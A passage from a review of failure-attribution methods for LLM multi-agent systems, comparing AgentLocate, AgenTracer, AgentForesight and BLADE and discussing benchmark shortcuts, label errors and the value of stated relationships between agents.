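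In AgentLocate, a judge proposes which agent and step caused the failure, and three evaluators review the proposal. Their feedback then trains the judge. With a small Qwen model reading whole logs of algorithm-generated Who&When runs, AgenTracer found the agent in 45% of cases and the step in 12%, while AgentLocate found them in 69% and 38%. On the hand-crafted runs, AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20, including training, while AgentLocate took 315 seconds and cost $0.15. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only 42 runs, and the comparison comes from AgentLocate's developers.

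Both methods wait until the run has failed. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to audit a run after every turn. Using only the turns so far, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies an agent and a step. An early alarm can prevent harmful actions that a replay can't undo, such as sending an email to a customer. Auditing during a run is also harder than auditing afterward, because whether an error is decisive depends partly on whether later agents can still recover from it.

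Zhang and colleagues collected about 2,300 successful and failed runs. They first trained the model on pairs of logs that differed by one turn, which contained the decisive error. This taught it to continue before that turn and raise an alarm after it. They then trained it further by rewarding it for identifying the right step and agent.

On held-out runs, AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 on a measure that combines missed errors and wrongly placed alarms, where 100 is perfect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model tested, scored 46.6. AgentForesight-7B raised a false alarm in 2.4% of successful runs, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An auditor that interrupted that many good runs would be hard to use.

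The results on Who&When are less convincing than they look. AgentForesight-7B has a reported step accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1, but the published percentages can't all come from the same number of runs. The simplest fractions that fit are 15 of 26 for AgentForesight-7B and 16 of 42 for GPT-4.1. If Zhang and colleagues counted only runs in which a model raised an alarm, AgentForesight-7B may have been more precise without finding more errors.

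### Simple cues that match a strong model

A judge can also score well without comparing any agents' actions. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested whether simple programs could find the faulty step or agent from partial information. On all three benchmarks they examined, one of these programs matched or beat GPT-4.1.

The clearest case is ALFAgent, a text-game agent with 311 runs in Who&When Pro. A word-counting classifier that read each step separately found the error in every run, whereas GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. An even simpler rule, picking the last step with any written reasoning, was right in 310 runs because the agent's steps contained no reasoning after the benchmark's builders injected the error.

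Xu and Gao then trained small models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but adding plausible reasoning after the error cut their accuracy by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most 9 points. The trained models had learned to look for where the reasoning stopped, a cue the other two mostly didn't rely on.

The second benchmark was AFTraj, the data on which Zhang and colleagues trained AgentForesight-7B. A classifier that read only the words of the current turn identified the faulty turn in 82 of 163 failures, exactly as many as GPT-4.1. The tie depends on the mix of failures:

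| Method | 108 injected failures | 55 natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading one turn | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

GPT-4.1 would lead by about eight points if there were equal numbers of both kinds. Xu and Gao did not test AgentForesight-7B, but its lead over general models was largest in maths and coding, and every coding failure in their test set was injected. Some of AgentForesight-7B's lead may come from recognising the wording of injected errors.

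A program that blamed every agent scored 49.2% on the usual measure for the third benchmark, Aegis, and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. That measure gives partial credit, so blaming every agent raises the score. When Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming exactly the right set of agents, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

Given these results, high scores on injected errors are weak evidence that a method can trace a failure between agents, especially if it trained on similar data. BLADE's scores on injected errors are less suspect because it needs no training and because Guo and colleagues removed a log field that would have revealed the injected step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs. The wording of a single message may still make injected errors easier to spot than natural ones. Xu and Gao note that this wording may just state the mistake, in which case a careful reader could find it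 too.

Natural failures have problems too. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 hand-crafted Who&When runs ended when a content filter stopped the orchestrator and the surrounding software submitted an answer that no agent had written. For most of these runs, the benchmark's label names an agent other than the orchestrator. They also had a model annotate 88 Who&When runs, and in 37 of these the error entered before the labelled step. Those labels may still be correct, because the first error isn't always the decisive one.

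### Localisation with and without relationships

None of these studies compares how well a judge finds the agent and step with and without relationships that a designer has stated. Guo and colleagues come closest. They gave the same judge different amounts of information about how the steps were related, and measured step accuracy:

| Information given to the judge | Hand-crafted | Algorithm-generated | Magentic-One | DyLAN |
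|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 24.1% | 50.0% | 78.7% | 52.6% |
| Also which steps depend on which | 27.6% | 51.6% | 78.4% | 53.9% |
| Also how agents used the information | 31.0% | 54.0% | 80.9% | 56.6% |
| The same information, randomly reassigned | 25.9% | 52.4% | 76.7% | 52.0% |

Knowing the dependencies alone helped little and slightly lowered accuracy on Magentic-One. Adding the findings about hand-offs raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.9 points compared with using the log alone. The largest gain amounts to four of the 58 hand-crafted runs. On the algorithm-generated runs, randomly reassigned information produced more than half of the gain, so not all of the improvement came from knowing the right relationships.

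A model inferred all these relationships from the log and may have got some wrong. Stated rules would avoid that source of error, but they could also direct attention away from failures they don't cover. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that two methods built around a fixed structure were less accurate at naming the agent responsible on some longer runs, and suggests this may be why.

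A direct test could give one judge the log of a bad merge and another the same log with the violated merge rule. Scoring it would require care, because the Orchestrator could have prevented the merge by waiting, and the Committer could have prevented it by comparing versions. A benchmark with one correct answer would mark one of these attributions as wrong. Xu and Gao note that some newer benchmarks, such as *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), accept several valid attributions for the same failure.
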